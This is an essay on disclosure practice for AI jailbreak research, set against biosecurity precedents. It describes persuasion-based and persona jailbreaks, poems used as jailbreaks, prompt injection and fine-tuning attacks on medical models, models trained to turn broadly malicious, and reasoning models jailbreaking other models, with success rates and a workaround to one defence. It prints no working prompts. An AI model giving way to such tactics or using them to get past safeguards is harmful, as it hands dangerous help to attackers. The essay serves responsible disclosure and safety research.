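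Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The average increase ranged from 7 percentage points for the weakest principles to 36 for the strongest, though the authors warn that these differences partly reflect how they worded each prompt.

Some replies that counted as compliance were not usable recipes, however. The team counted a reply as partial compliance if it named chemicals but left out details such as quantities or temperatures. The headline rates include these partial answers, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. An AI model graded the replies, and human raters who checked 70 conversations mostly agreed with it.

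The 16-point increase is much smaller than the first study's 39 points. The authors attribute this partly to the newer models and partly to the insult request, which was easier. But the insult request can't explain much of the gap, since the increase for lidocaine alone was 38 points in 2025, although lidocaine may itself have been an easy case.

### What the Wharton group published

The 2025 preprint contains the full prompts for both main requests and a sample answer to each. Some of the answers describe how to make lidocaine. The preprint does not mention telling OpenAI or depositing the data. It also does not mention consulting an ethics board, though a study without human participants would not normally need to.

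The printed answers were probably harmless. Fortune (2025) describes lidocaine as a legal drug, and doctors and dentists use it every day. The sample answers also give different routes to the same compound, so some of them may well be wrong. The team did not test the chemistry because it graded replies only on whether they explained how to make the drug. By the reasoning of Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak that produces such answers does not help an attacker.

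The prompts are different because a reader can replace lidocaine with something more dangerous. They also worked when the researchers tested two other drugs and three other insults. Across 70,000 conversations, compliance rose by an average of 28 points, less than in the main test. The prompts were less effective on the larger GPT-4o, where compliance rose by only 10 points even after the researchers excluded cases in which the model always or never complied.

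For the 2026 study, the group's website shows one example pair of prompts for each principle. Each prompt asks the same model for the same steroid compound, and the group cut most of the compliant answers off before the procedure. This is a sensible change from 2025, because the substances in the 2026 study are regulated. The group was more cautious with outputs than with prompts, as Menz and colleagues were with their false cancer articles.

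The university's publicity also spread the wording. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, paraphrases one of the 2026 prompt pairs closely enough that a reader could reconstruct it, and reports that the change of wording raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. If the journal had asked the authors to redact their prompts, that would have achieved little unless the request also covered the press material. Medical journals already tell authors what they may say to reporters before publication, so an editor could fairly easily add a line about prompts.

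### What the authors say about misuse

The Wharton researchers discuss misuse openly but briefly. The website for the 2025 study has a sentence about bad actors who might fabricate credentials or otherwise manipulate a model, then says the results matter mainly for what they reveal about AI systems. By 2026 the warning was more prominent. Meincke and colleagues write that a malicious user needs no technical tools, because everyone knows the tactics. Cialdini told Dolan that everyone should recognise that people who understand psychology can talk AI systems into giving harmful information.

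Printed prompts have become more useful to attackers as models have improved. The argument that printing them gives attackers little, because everybody already knows how to flatter or hurry someone, was fairly good in 2025 but is weaker for newer models. Meincke and Shapiro say these models often detect an obvious tactic and then become much less likely to comply. The researchers had to write subtler versions, one of which they describe in the interview, and a reader who copies a tested prompt saves that work.

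The advantage of a persuasion prompt is still modest on average. If repeated attempts were independent, a user who sent the control request twice would get at least one compliant reply up to 58% of the time, compared with 51% for a single attempt with a persuasion prompt. The true figure would be lower than 58% because compliance varies by substance. For a few combinations, such as the one that rose from 6% to 66%, the prompt would help far more than a second try. An editor who wanted to redact selectively could start with those.

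Knowledge at Wharton also quotes Meincke as doubting that the problem will ever disappear completely. If he is right, researchers who waited for a full fix would never publish. The companies could still use early notice to train their models against the tested prompts, and the team could have given that notice and still eventually published everything.

### Why experimenters need the exact wording

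The control conditions in the 2025 study are an unusually strong reason to print prompts. None of the seven lidocaine controls was supposed to persuade the model, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% with one control to 99.9% with another. Wording the researchers regarded as neutral changed the result more than most of the principles did. The average of 33.3% therefore depends heavily on which controls the team happened to write.

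Readers can see from the prompts, but not from the two averages, that some controls contain a weaker form of the tactic while others omit it, and that a pair may differ in more than the principle. In psychology, the experiment consists of that comparison, so readers could not have judged whether a condition deserved the name "authority" or "social proof" if the paper had given only the label. Openness guidelines in social science also encourage authors to share such materials.

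A team could allow this scrutiny without printing everything. It could print the insult prompts in full, since they use the same tactics as the drug prompts and the worst outcome is a rude word. It could then give the drug prompts to reviewers and offer them to other researchers under controlled access. Readers could inspect the logic of each pair, although an attacker could still adapt the published version to another request. This precaution would hardly have been worthwhile for lidocaine, but it would have been more useful for the regulated substances of 2026, provided the team also kept the wording out of its publicity.

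### A close reading of a jailbreak already in circulation

In *Blind Compliance*, a November preprint, Ackles and Whitson (2026) interpret a jailbreak that a hobbyist built mainly for Claude and distributes online. The jailbreak is persona-based: it tells the model to play a character who will do what the model would refuse. Ackles and Whitson, who describe themselves as survivors of prolonged coercive control, compare its language with the tactics of abusive partners.

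They take those tactics from Evan Stark's book *Coercive Control* and group them into 16 categories, such as surveillance, isolation and threat. Then they go through the jailbreak line by line and number the places where they see each category. They argue that the exchange between user and model repeats the structure of an abusive relationship, though they don't claim that the model suffers. They also argue that studies which count only harmful outputs miss this structure.

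The preprint reproduces several pages of the jailbreak. Ackles and Whitson removed examples of malicious or harmful content, cut some writing-style instructions for length, and left out another segment of the prompt. They also cite the public page where the complete text is available, so the redaction spares readers who would rather not see instructions for making a weapon but does not prevent others from finding them.

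In a section on ethics, the authors give two reasons for publishing. The text already circulates freely among jailbreakers but gets little study elsewhere, so they expect the paper to help security researchers more than it helps the jailbreaks spread or work better. They also say their kind of analysis could not make its case without reproducing the text.

The claim about circulation is well supported. The forum where the creator promotes the jailbreak has 37,000 visitors a week, so an academic preprint is unlikely to reach many people who wanted such a prompt and could not already find it. The printed version is also the one its creator recommends for Claude Opus models before Opus 5.5, and he has built a different one for Opus 5.5. Still, the preprint saves someone who has never visited the forum the small effort of finding the jailbreak's name, its location and its creator's advice about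 which version to use.

Ackles and Whitson also considered whether directly linking jailbreaks to research on coercive control might make future jailbreaks more effective. The prompt was already public, but their systematic comparison was new, so the prompt's earlier circulation does not remove this risk. They judged that defenders will gain more than attackers. This is plausible, since the prompt's creator had evidently arrived at many of these tactics already, but the preprint does not test it. Withholding the whole prompt would not have reduced the risk from publishing the analysis.

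The claim that the analysis needs the text is only partly convincing. Close reading depends on quotation because readers must be able to disagree with the author's interpretation. One reader may see a threat in a line where another sees clumsy characterisation, and a paraphrase would give only the author's reading. But this justifies quoting only the lines under discussion. Some long passages in the preprint have no category number, including one about requests for code, and the authors had removed other passages without damaging their argument.

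They could have printed only the numbered lines, with a short description of the text between them. Readers could have checked almost every interpretation, and nobody could have pasted the result into a chatbot and expected it to work. Where the argument depends on repetition, they could have given the number of repetitions. The reference to the full text would still be a problem, because scholars are expected to say where their sources are. An author could name the forum and the date without giving the exact page, and keep an archived copy for reviewers.

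The preprint does not mention telling Anthropic. The company may well have known already, because the prompt had been on a public forum since the spring, but the authors would have lost nothing by reporting it.

Ackles and Whitson prepared the paper for the 2027 meeting of FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In their working notes, included as an appendix, they list a statement on generative AI use as required and a statement on ethical considerations as expected, and they write that the ethics statement must cover the close reading of the jailbreak. They might have discussed the matter anyway, but the expectation gave them a reason to write down their thinking, which readers can now dispute.

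### The poems that a research team kept private

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), a team in Rome, begin *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* with Plato's wish to banish poets from the ideal city. They draw their question from literature but use the method of a machine learning benchmark to test whether models that refuse a harmful request in prose will answer it in verse.

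The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe by their criteria. The rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for GPT-5 nano. They then had another AI model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse, and 43% of the replies to the verse versions were unsafe, compared with 8% for the prose versions.

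The paper withholds the poems, as news reports said. It leaves out operational details "to maintain safety" and prints a harmless poem with a similar structure instead. The researchers told WIRED, whose report is archived by the AI Incident Database, that the real poems were too dangerous to share. Their caution was reasonable, since eight of the 20 poems were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

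It is less clear how much the caution achieved. The paper's title reveals the class of method, and the harmless poem works as a redacted template. The researchers told WIRED they were being careful because writing such verse is "probably easier than one might think", but that is an equally good reason to doubt that withholding 20 examples will keep the method from anyone. The paper's experiment with 1,200 requests shows that a program can produce working verse in bulk. The team withheld a small set of tested texts on very dangerous subjects, which would have saved an attacker some trial and error.

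Other researchers could continue the work from a description of the method, without the poems. Within weeks, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied the method to Portuguese. The Beijing team that borrowed techniques from the BMJ study also worked from a description.

Checking the original result is harder. The results include a prose comparison for the 1,200 converted requests but none for the 20 poems, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 62% was due to the verse. Anyone who had the poems could test this by writing plain versions. Replies also counted as unsafe if they merely showed willingness to engage with a harmful request, and the paper shows only the opening words of two such replies. Some of the successes may have contained nothing useful to a criminal.

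Readers can find some of the paper's mistakes without seeing the poems. The text puts the success rate for Anthropic's models at 45% to 55%, but the detailed results for the three models are 10%, 35% and 45%. The paper also says that every kind of model became more vulnerable, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to the converted verse than to the prose. These errors don't overturn the main finding, but they are a reason for independent checks. Giving reviewers and other laboratories controlled access to the poems would have allowed such checks at little risk.

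According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, the researchers warned all the companies before publishing, and Bisconti said that only Anthropic replied, to say it was reviewing the findings. The paper's sections on methods and limitations do not mention the warning, so anyone counting disclosures from papers alone could easily miss this one.

The next table sets the choices side by side.

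| Work | Prompts | Outputs | Notice to companies | Reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Printed in full for the two main requests | Sample answers printed | Not mentioned | None |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 study in PNAS | Examples on the group's website, article not checked | Mostly shortened on the website, article not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
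| Ackles and Whitson, preprint | Long extracts, with a reference to the full text | Harmful examples removed | Not mentioned | The text circulates already, and the analysis needs it |
| Bisconti and colleagues, preprint | Withheld, with a harmless poem in their place | Opening words of two unsafe replies | Yes, according to eWeek | Safety |
| Law review articles and court filings | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

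### Prompts as proof in a lawsuit

Litigants have a different reason to reveal a prompt, because they may lose without it. Suppose a newspaper sues an AI company because a chatbot reproduces its articles. The newspaper has to prove this, and the company will want to know what the newspaper's staff typed. If they asked an ordinary question, the newspaper can argue that any reader could get its articles free, but if they used a jailbreak, the company can reply that its customers do not behave that way. If the newspaper's lawyer described the prompt only in general terms, the company could claim it was manipulative.

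The same would be true if a family sued over advice on self-harm. The court would need to see how the conversation developed, since the company's responsibility might depend on whether the user had worked hard to get past the safeguards.

Courts can also limit who sees such material. In the United States, the public can normally read what the parties file, but a party can file a redacted copy and ask the judge to seal the full exhibit. The judge, the opposing lawyers and their experts then work from the full version. This controlled access is better supervised than what most authors could arrange, but someone has to request the seal. An AI company has an obvious motive to keep a working exploit prompt out of the public record, while a plaintiff who wants publicity may prefer to leave it public.

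Coordinated disclosure is difficult in litigation. If a plaintiff attaches the prompt to a public complaint, anyone can read it on the same day the developer does. Warning the developer two or three months earlier would give it time to fix the flaw, but the plaintiff might then be unable to repeat the demonstration in front of an expert. Careful records made before the warning would reduce that problem. Fixing the flaw during the case carries little legal risk for the developer, because US federal evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair as proof of fault.

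A legal scholar writing about the dispute needs the prompt's exact wording less than the lawyers do. For an argument about copyright or liability, it usually matters whether the request was ordinary or manipulative, how many attempts it took and what the model produced. The scholar can report all of this without quoting the prompt, and can cite a transcript on file if the exact words matter. But when the prompt is in an unsealed exhibit, even a cautious scholar will probably lead readers to it, because a proper footnote identifies the document.

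## What reviewers asked for in published peer review files

A published paper shows what its authors disclosed, but not whether a reviewer asked them to add or remove the prompts. The best public evidence is in the peer review files that some journals publish. Two such files, from Nature Communications and Nature, cover studies that made AI models behave harmfully. No reviewer in either file asked whether readers could misuse the paper, or whether the authors had warned a company or should withhold anything.

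### What the files contain and leave out

Several Nature journals publish a review file with many or all of their papers. The BMJ posts the review history of its research articles, and PLOS journals let authors choose whether to publish theirs. Some BMC journals list the steps of the process by date. The *Peer review reports* for a study of a self-care course for trainee doctors list each report and reply under the manuscript version it concerned, and name some of the reviewers.

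Published files show only part of the process, however. Journals do not normally publish files for papers they reject, so a manuscript that an editor turned down as too dangerous leaves no public record. Editors' discussions among themselves stay private. Many journals also give reviewers a separate box for confidential comments to the editor, and a reviewer who thought a prompt was dangerous might well say so there.

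Published peer review files can also omit earlier rounds of review. In a 2020 file, Nature Communications told readers that another journal had already reviewed the manuscript, and that the file left out those reports and redacted any mention of them. Nature Biotechnology's *Peer Review File* for a 2026 paper on protein design has gaps because one reviewer did not agree to publication.

A published review file can itself disclose hazardous material. Nature's *Peer Review File* for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, begins with a list of possible reasons for redactions (patient confidentiality, unpublished data and third-party material) that does not include dangerous content. In their replies, the authors quote several outputs from their altered models, including encouragement to self-harm. These quotations are short and gave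 the referees useful evidence. But if a reviewer of a jailbreak paper asked for the exact prompts and the authors pasted them into their reply, the journal could publish wording that the article left out.

### A medical study that printed its prompts

In October 2025, Nature Communications published *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine and the University of Maryland. (The lead author is not the Yang of the DeepSeek study.) They tested two ways of corrupting a medical AI system. One was prompt injection, a harmful instruction hidden from the system's users. The other was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, in this case deliberately bad medical answers. An attacker could then pass the altered model on to others.

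The team gave the models summaries of real hospital notes and asked about vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. GPT-4o normally recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 88% of the patients, but this fell to 6% with the hidden instruction and 20% after fine-tuning on the bad answers. Its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to about 60% under either attack. The fine-tuned models still did about as well as properly trained ones on three standard medical question sets, so a hospital that checked only general competence would probably miss the tampering.

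The article prints all seven prompts, including three malicious ones. Those three are short, plain instructions that anyone with access to a chatbot's hidden settings could write unaided, so printing them gave an attacker very little. Releasing the altered models would have helped an attacker more, by saving the work of training them. The article's data statement does not mention the altered models or the bad answers. It directs readers to the two collections of patient records and the numbers behind the figures.

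The authors also supplied code, which one reviewer read but did not run. They told the reviewers that they could not share the original hospital notes because of the database's rules on patient data.

### Three rounds of comments

Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* for the study covers two rounds of review. It also includes much of an earlier round at another journal, because the authors quote that journal's reviewers at length in their first letter. The reviewer numbers change after that letter, so the reviewer who doubted that the prompts counted as attacks is number 2 there and number 3 afterwards.

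At the earlier journal, a reviewer complained that the paper did not explain in enough detail how the authors made and chose their adversarial samples, which cast doubt on whether others could reproduce the results. The authors answered by pointing to the pages that described the process and contained the prompts. The prompts therefore seem to have been in the manuscript already, so the reviewer probably did not cause their publication. Still, the reviewer wanted more detail and did not ask whether any of it would help an attacker.

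The same reviewer asked for clearer terms, success rates for the attacks, more models and a fuller discussion of defences. Another thought it odd that the models recommended vaccination so rarely. The authors checked, found a mistake in their evaluation, and corrected the code and the results. The reviewers were careful, so inattention is a poor explanation for why they didn't mention misuse.

At Nature Communications, Reviewer 1 wanted the authors to test another defence and discuss how model updates might affect the attacks. Reviewer 2 was satisfied and thought the paper should reach readers "now" because the field was moving fast. Reviewer 3 considered the models out of date and listed newer ones the authors could have tested, and the authors added GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Reviewer 3 also asked how summarising the notes affected the results, whether leaving out short notes biased the sample,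 and whether an analysis of the altered models' internal numbers had any practical use. The reviewer wanted the code split into separate modules instead of one long notebook, and noticed that the newest models were missing from it.

Reviewer 3 raised the short notes again in the second round, and the authors added an explanation. But the published article gives the cut-off as 1,000 characters in one place and 200 in another. The authors' letters suggest that the 200 was meant to be a word count.

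Two of these requests had consequences for security that nobody in the file discusses. Testing newer models made the results more relevant to doctors, but it also showed attackers which current products were vulnerable. Less obviously, the request for another defence led the team to show that attackers could weaken that defence. Reviewer 1 had suggested rewording a model's input text and checking whether the answers change. Rewording lowered the average success rate of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points, but by only about 10 points when the attacker expected this defence and trained the model differently.

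Publishing a way around the defence was reasonable, because a hospital that relied on the defence without knowing its weakness would be worse off. But the paper included this workaround because a reviewer had asked for a defence. IEEE S&P's rule on new modes of attack would have covered the addition.

The file comes closest to discussing harm in a disagreement about tone. Reviewer 3 wanted a less "alarmist" end to the abstract because they considered the attacks somewhat artificial. The authors replied that people who use an ordinary model may not know that somebody has already tampered with it. Both were arguing about how dangerous the attacks were, and neither addressed whether the paper made them more likely.

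None of the reviewers asked whether the team had told the companies. This is understandable, since the attacks require control over a system's hidden instructions or its training, and no single patch would stop them. But the team fine-tuned its GPT models through Microsoft's Azure service, which accepted a thousand harmful medical answers as training data. The article does not mention reporting this to Microsoft or OpenAI, which could have used the information to improve their screening.

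### Similar silence in a Nature file

Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The study is comparable to jailbreak research because it shows how to make a model harmful and releases the training data for doing so, though it is not a jailbreak, since the user may ask something innocent.

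The file contains reports from three referees but only two independent opinions, because the third referee reviewed the paper jointly with one of the others. Referee 1 recommended acceptance and mainly wanted the authors to explain their ideas better. Referee 2 had serious doubts and asked for tests in other subject areas, more questions, checks of the AI grader against human judgement, and a different name for the effect. The referee also asked the authors to evaluate possible defences or argue that none could work. The authors cited other teams' work on defences and said new experiments were beyond the paper's scope. Referee 2 objected again in the second round.

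The referees saw openness as a clear advantage. Referee 3 called the code and training data "a valuable resource for the community". Referee 1 considered the paper important partly because they expected it to inspire more research on simple attacks that corrupt training data. This is normal praise from a scientist, but someone assessing the risk of misuse would have wanted to know who else might try such attacks.

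In their first reply, the authors mention that OpenAI's automated checks on training data had failed to recognise their datasets as malicious. This disclosed a weakness in a commercial service, and the same document links to the datasets. No referee asked in the next round whether OpenAI knew about the weakness. Asking would have had little practical value by then, because the team had posted a preprint in February 2025 and OpenAI's own researchers had already published follow-up work. Reviewers often see a paper too late to keep anything in it private, but they can still ask whether the authors warned the company before posting it.

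The file also shows that conversations with the editor can easily go unrecorded. The authors mention discussing one of Referee 2's demands with the editor, who told them they did not have to repeat other teams' experiments. Readers would not otherwise know about this discussion, and the authors might have had no reason to mention a phone call from an editor about misuse.

### A jailbreak paper that withheld its prompts

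In February 2026, Nature Communications published a much more cautious paper, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026). The researchers instructed four AI models to jailbreak nine others in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests on subjects such as poisons, weapons and self-harm. For 68 of the 70, at least one pairing of models produced an answer with the highest harm score, reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The paper's headline success rate of 97% is this share of requests, not the chance that a single attempt will work. Claude 4 Sonnet gave answers with the highest score to about 3% of the requests, and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

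Hagendorff and colleagues withheld the instructions they gave the attacking models, the 70 requests and the models' responses, though researchers can ask for all of these. In their ethics statement, they give the findings' dual-use risks as the reason. The redaction probably had some value, because a brief order to jailbreak the other models did not seem to work without the more detailed instructions. But they do report which kinds of persuasion the attacking models used and how often, so a skilled reader would have a good starting point.

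The statement calls "responsible disclosure" essential, but the article does not mention telling any of the seven companies whose models the team attacked. The phrase seems to mean publishing carefully here, rather than telling the companies first.

Hagendorff and colleagues present the withholding as their own decision, but a reviewer or editor may have suggested it, since authors do not always credit such advice. Within four months, the same journal published one paper with all its prompts and another with none of the wording that mattered most. This difference would be sensible if somebody had compared the dangers, but it would also be expected if the journal left the choice to authors.

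The table sets out what the reviewers asked for. "Earlier journal" refers to the comments that the authors quote in their first letter.

| Reviewers | Main requests | Code and data | Misuse, notice to companies or withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical study, earlier journal | More detail on the adversarial samples, clearer terms, success rates, more models, defences | No request to withhold anything | Not raised in the comments quoted |
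| Medical study, Reviewer 1 | Another defence, effect of model updates | No comment | Not raised |
| Medical study, Reviewer 2 | None, recommended publication | No comment | Not raised |
| Medical study, Reviewer 3 | Newer models, clearer definition of the attacks, sampling, calmer abstract | Tidier code that includes the newest models | Not raised |
| Nature study, Referee 1 | Clearer concepts and hypotheses | No comment on release | Not raised |
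| Nature study, Referees 2 and 3 | Other subject areas, better tests, defences, a new name for the effect | Praise for complete code and public datasets | Not raised |
| Hagendorff and colleagues, Nature Communications | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Menz and colleagues, The BMJ | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### When reviewers do ask about safety

Reviewers in these fields can take an interest in safety, at least when a paper introduces a new model. Nature published a paper on the DeepSeek-R1 model in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the model's training data and safety. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said that without such openness, it is very hard to tell whether these systems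 pose risks.

Tunstall's argument is sound for a new model, because outsiders cannot judge a product whose maker says nothing about it. It also helps explain why a reviewer might never think to ask for less detail. If secrecy is the usual problem with AI companies, more disclosure looks safer, and a reviewer has to recognise that a working exploit prompt is an exception.

At least one critic thought the review of DeepSeek-R1 had not gone far enough. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance researcher, proposes independent audits, mandatory data documentation, and ethics review by people from several disciplines. These ethics reviewers might catch dangerous material in an appendix, provided they considered the article as well as the model.

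### How much two files can prove

Two peer review files with no comment about misuse are very weak evidence about reviewers in general. If half of all peer review files contained such a comment, two picked at random would both lack one a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two files without a comment rule out only rates above 78%. Lowering that limit below 10% would take about thirty files, all without a comment.

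The files were also not a random selection. Both are for papers that a journal accepted, and both papers relied heavily on fine-tuning, where the wording of a prompt matters less than in a jailbreak. A reviewer who saw fifty working prompts for getting advice on self-harm might react differently. Reviewers of a paper that already withholds its prompts, as Hagendorff and colleagues' does, may also have nothing left to request.

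A larger study could begin with papers whose authors had a real choice about what to disclose. The BMJ's peer review history for the 2024 disinformation study would be a good candidate. The study's authors published their prompts but restricted the full set of outputs, and the reviewers' reports might show who suggested the restriction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, published in Nature Communications in 2025, would be another. The researchers would need to compare the first submitted version with the published one, since a team may remove a prompt after the editor raises it privately.

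Neither file contains an editorial note saying that anyone had assessed the risk of misuse. The editors may have consulted someone anyway, since they have no evident duty to report it. Nature journals already put notes at the top of their review files to explain missing reports and redactions. Editors who had taken advice on misuse could add a sentence there saying so, which would let readers know the risk had been considered without revealing anything about the prompt.

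## How life science journals have handled hazardous papers

Biology editors have dealt with dangerous papers for more than twenty years. They have consulted security experts, agreed to redact articles and, in 2025, published a study whose most sensitive data is available only from an outside body. No reviewer in the two peer review files raised misuse, so the biology cases are better evidence of what happens when a journal raises that concern.

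### The editors' statement of 2003

In late 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and officials in the Bush administration began to press for limits on what scientists could publish. Journal editors wanted to set their own limits first. In February 2003 some of them joined with scientists and security specialists, as the Journal Editors and Authors Group, to issue the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. The group included the editors of Nature and PNAS, a deputy editor of the New England Journal of Medicine and a senior editor of JAMA.

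The signatories agreed that when an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, "the paper should be modified or not published" (quoted in *Journals censor results that could fuel bioterror*, Times Higher Education). They also affirmed that journals should print enough detail for other scientists to reproduce a result, and admitted that they could not define dangerous information with a list. An editor who receives a jailbreak paper also has to limit harm while publishing enough detail for others to reproduce the result, and has no better definition of dangerous information.

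Both medical journals belong to ICMJE, whose shared recommendations contain nothing about misuse. Many medical journals follow those recommendations today, but ICMJE never added the principle that the two journals' editors accepted in 2003.

In 2005, PNAS chose to publish a paper by two researchers who had estimated how many people terrorists could kill by putting botulinum toxin into the milk supply, and who wanted to show how to protect it. Holtcamp (2012) recounts in *One Study, Two Paths* that the US health department had asked the journal not to publish. An accompanying editorial defended the public's right to know of the danger and argued that open inquiry makes people safer.

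Editors need to know enough about the threat to judge such cases well. Holtcamp's other example is a Journal of Virology paper on a modified mousepox virus, which raised concern that someone could use the same technique on smallpox. Neither the authors nor the editors could see the government's classified information about who might have smallpox. Medical journal editors have a milder version of this problem with jailbreaks, since they seldom know whether a prompt is already common knowledge among people who attack chatbots.

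### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to Nature. The editors recognised that someone could use the results to make a weapon. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review, they put the papers through special review and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to publish them. The US government had created this board after the anthrax attacks, and its members held security clearances. In January 2011 the board had held a session with the editors on how journals should review dual-use research, according to Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use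 Research*.

In December 2011 all 23 board members voted to recommend that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, which researchers with a good reason could get separately. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals agreed to it in principle. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, their condition was that the US government create a way for qualified people to obtain the missing details, and Science asked for a "written, transparent plan".

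The US government never produced a system for sharing the withheld details with researchers who needed them. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication of the two H5N1 papers. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to look at revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote at the end of March to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

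Officials and board members gave different reasons for the reversal. NIH, the US agency that had funded both studies, cited clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease, security information, and the value of the findings for flu surveillance. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". These accounts are compatible, since the board may have both come to think the papers less dangerous and seen that its first recommendation could not work.

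NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April. The Dutch government was then still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to Science, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Nature published Kawaoka's study on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The editors did nearly everything one could ask of them. They noticed the danger without prompting, found expert advice, accepted a redaction, and asked who would look after the redacted material. The plan failed because nobody would manage access to that material. Researchers who publish chatbot studies and offer their prompts "on reasonable request" take on this job themselves, often without saying how they will check a stranger's identity or what will happen when they change universities.

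### Horsepox and the US list of agents

While the board was reconsidering, the White House issued a policy meant to identify hazardous biology research before anyone did the experiments. Editors are badly placed to assess such work, and a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that reviewers would look closely at a federally funded proposal if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Funders could then require precautions, ask for a redacted publication or refuse to fund the work.

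The next big dispute fell outside that policy. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada, had rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had rejected the paper, and predicted that it would eventually be published somewhere. PLOS ONE published it on 19 January 2018, after the journal's own committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

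Critics thought the committee had got it wrong. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) called the work a red line in biosecurity, because the same techniques apply directly to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated forty years ago. Evans defended the paper in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, saying the team had described nothing "that isn't well-known in the field". Some virologists agreed that the paper was no great technical advance, but Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, said it contained things he would not have known how to do.

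Authors who publish jailbreaks also argue that the method is already public. The horsepox dispute shows why an editor should be slow to accept this on the author's word alone. Evans had worked with these viruses for years and may well have found every step obvious, but an outsider might still learn a good deal from seeing the steps in order, with the difficulties already solved. A referee can usefully ask whether the paper combines known pieces in a way that saves a less skilled reader work.

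In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, a reply to critics, Noyce and Evans (2018) acknowledged that probably no virus is now beyond the reach of synthetic biology. That can be read as a reason to publish, because governments need to know, or as a reason to leave out the instructions, because the warning does not depend on them.

Pandora Report (2024) later examined how the American system would have treated the same project. As written, the biosecurity policies would not have applied. Horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents, and the provision on reviving extinct agents covered only those 15. The work was also privately funded, and the 2012 policy covered only government research. A university's biosafety committee would probably have reviewed the project anyway, but mainly because of the danger to laboratory staff.

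The two rejections delayed publication but didn't prevent it, the usual weakness of leaving the decision to individual journals. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, instead proposed peer review early in the research, starting with work on synthetic viruses and gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population). A jailbreak study could go through something similar. Researchers would decide what to do with a successful prompt before running the first test, when they don't yet have an exciting result to show.

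US policy has been unsettled since then. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump rescinded it by executive order. Resnik, an NIH bioethicist who has studied journals' practices since before the bird flu dispute, notes that the order made transparency one of its principles. He wants journals, too, to be open about how they review dual-use papers.

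### What surveys of editors found

The famous cases make these practices look more common than they are. In a study published in 2011, Resnik and several colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life science journals. Of the 155 (39%) that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and 9 (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. Editors with a policy were probably more inclined to answer, so the true share of journals with one may have been lower. It would have been 3% if none of the journals that did not reply had a policy.

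In the written replies, one editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Editors in psychology or law may be similarly unfamiliar with jailbreaks, and a policy that relies on them to recognise the term "dual-use research" will fail to reach editors who would see the problem at once if the policy described it in ordinary words.

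An online survey published in 2012 covered 127 chief editors of life science journals in 27 countries. Three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider biosecurity risks during review. Only 11 had any experience of a biosecurity review, and none had ever refused a paper on those grounds. The absence of refusals is weak evidence that journals are lax or that dangerous papers are rare, because so few of these editors had faced the decision.

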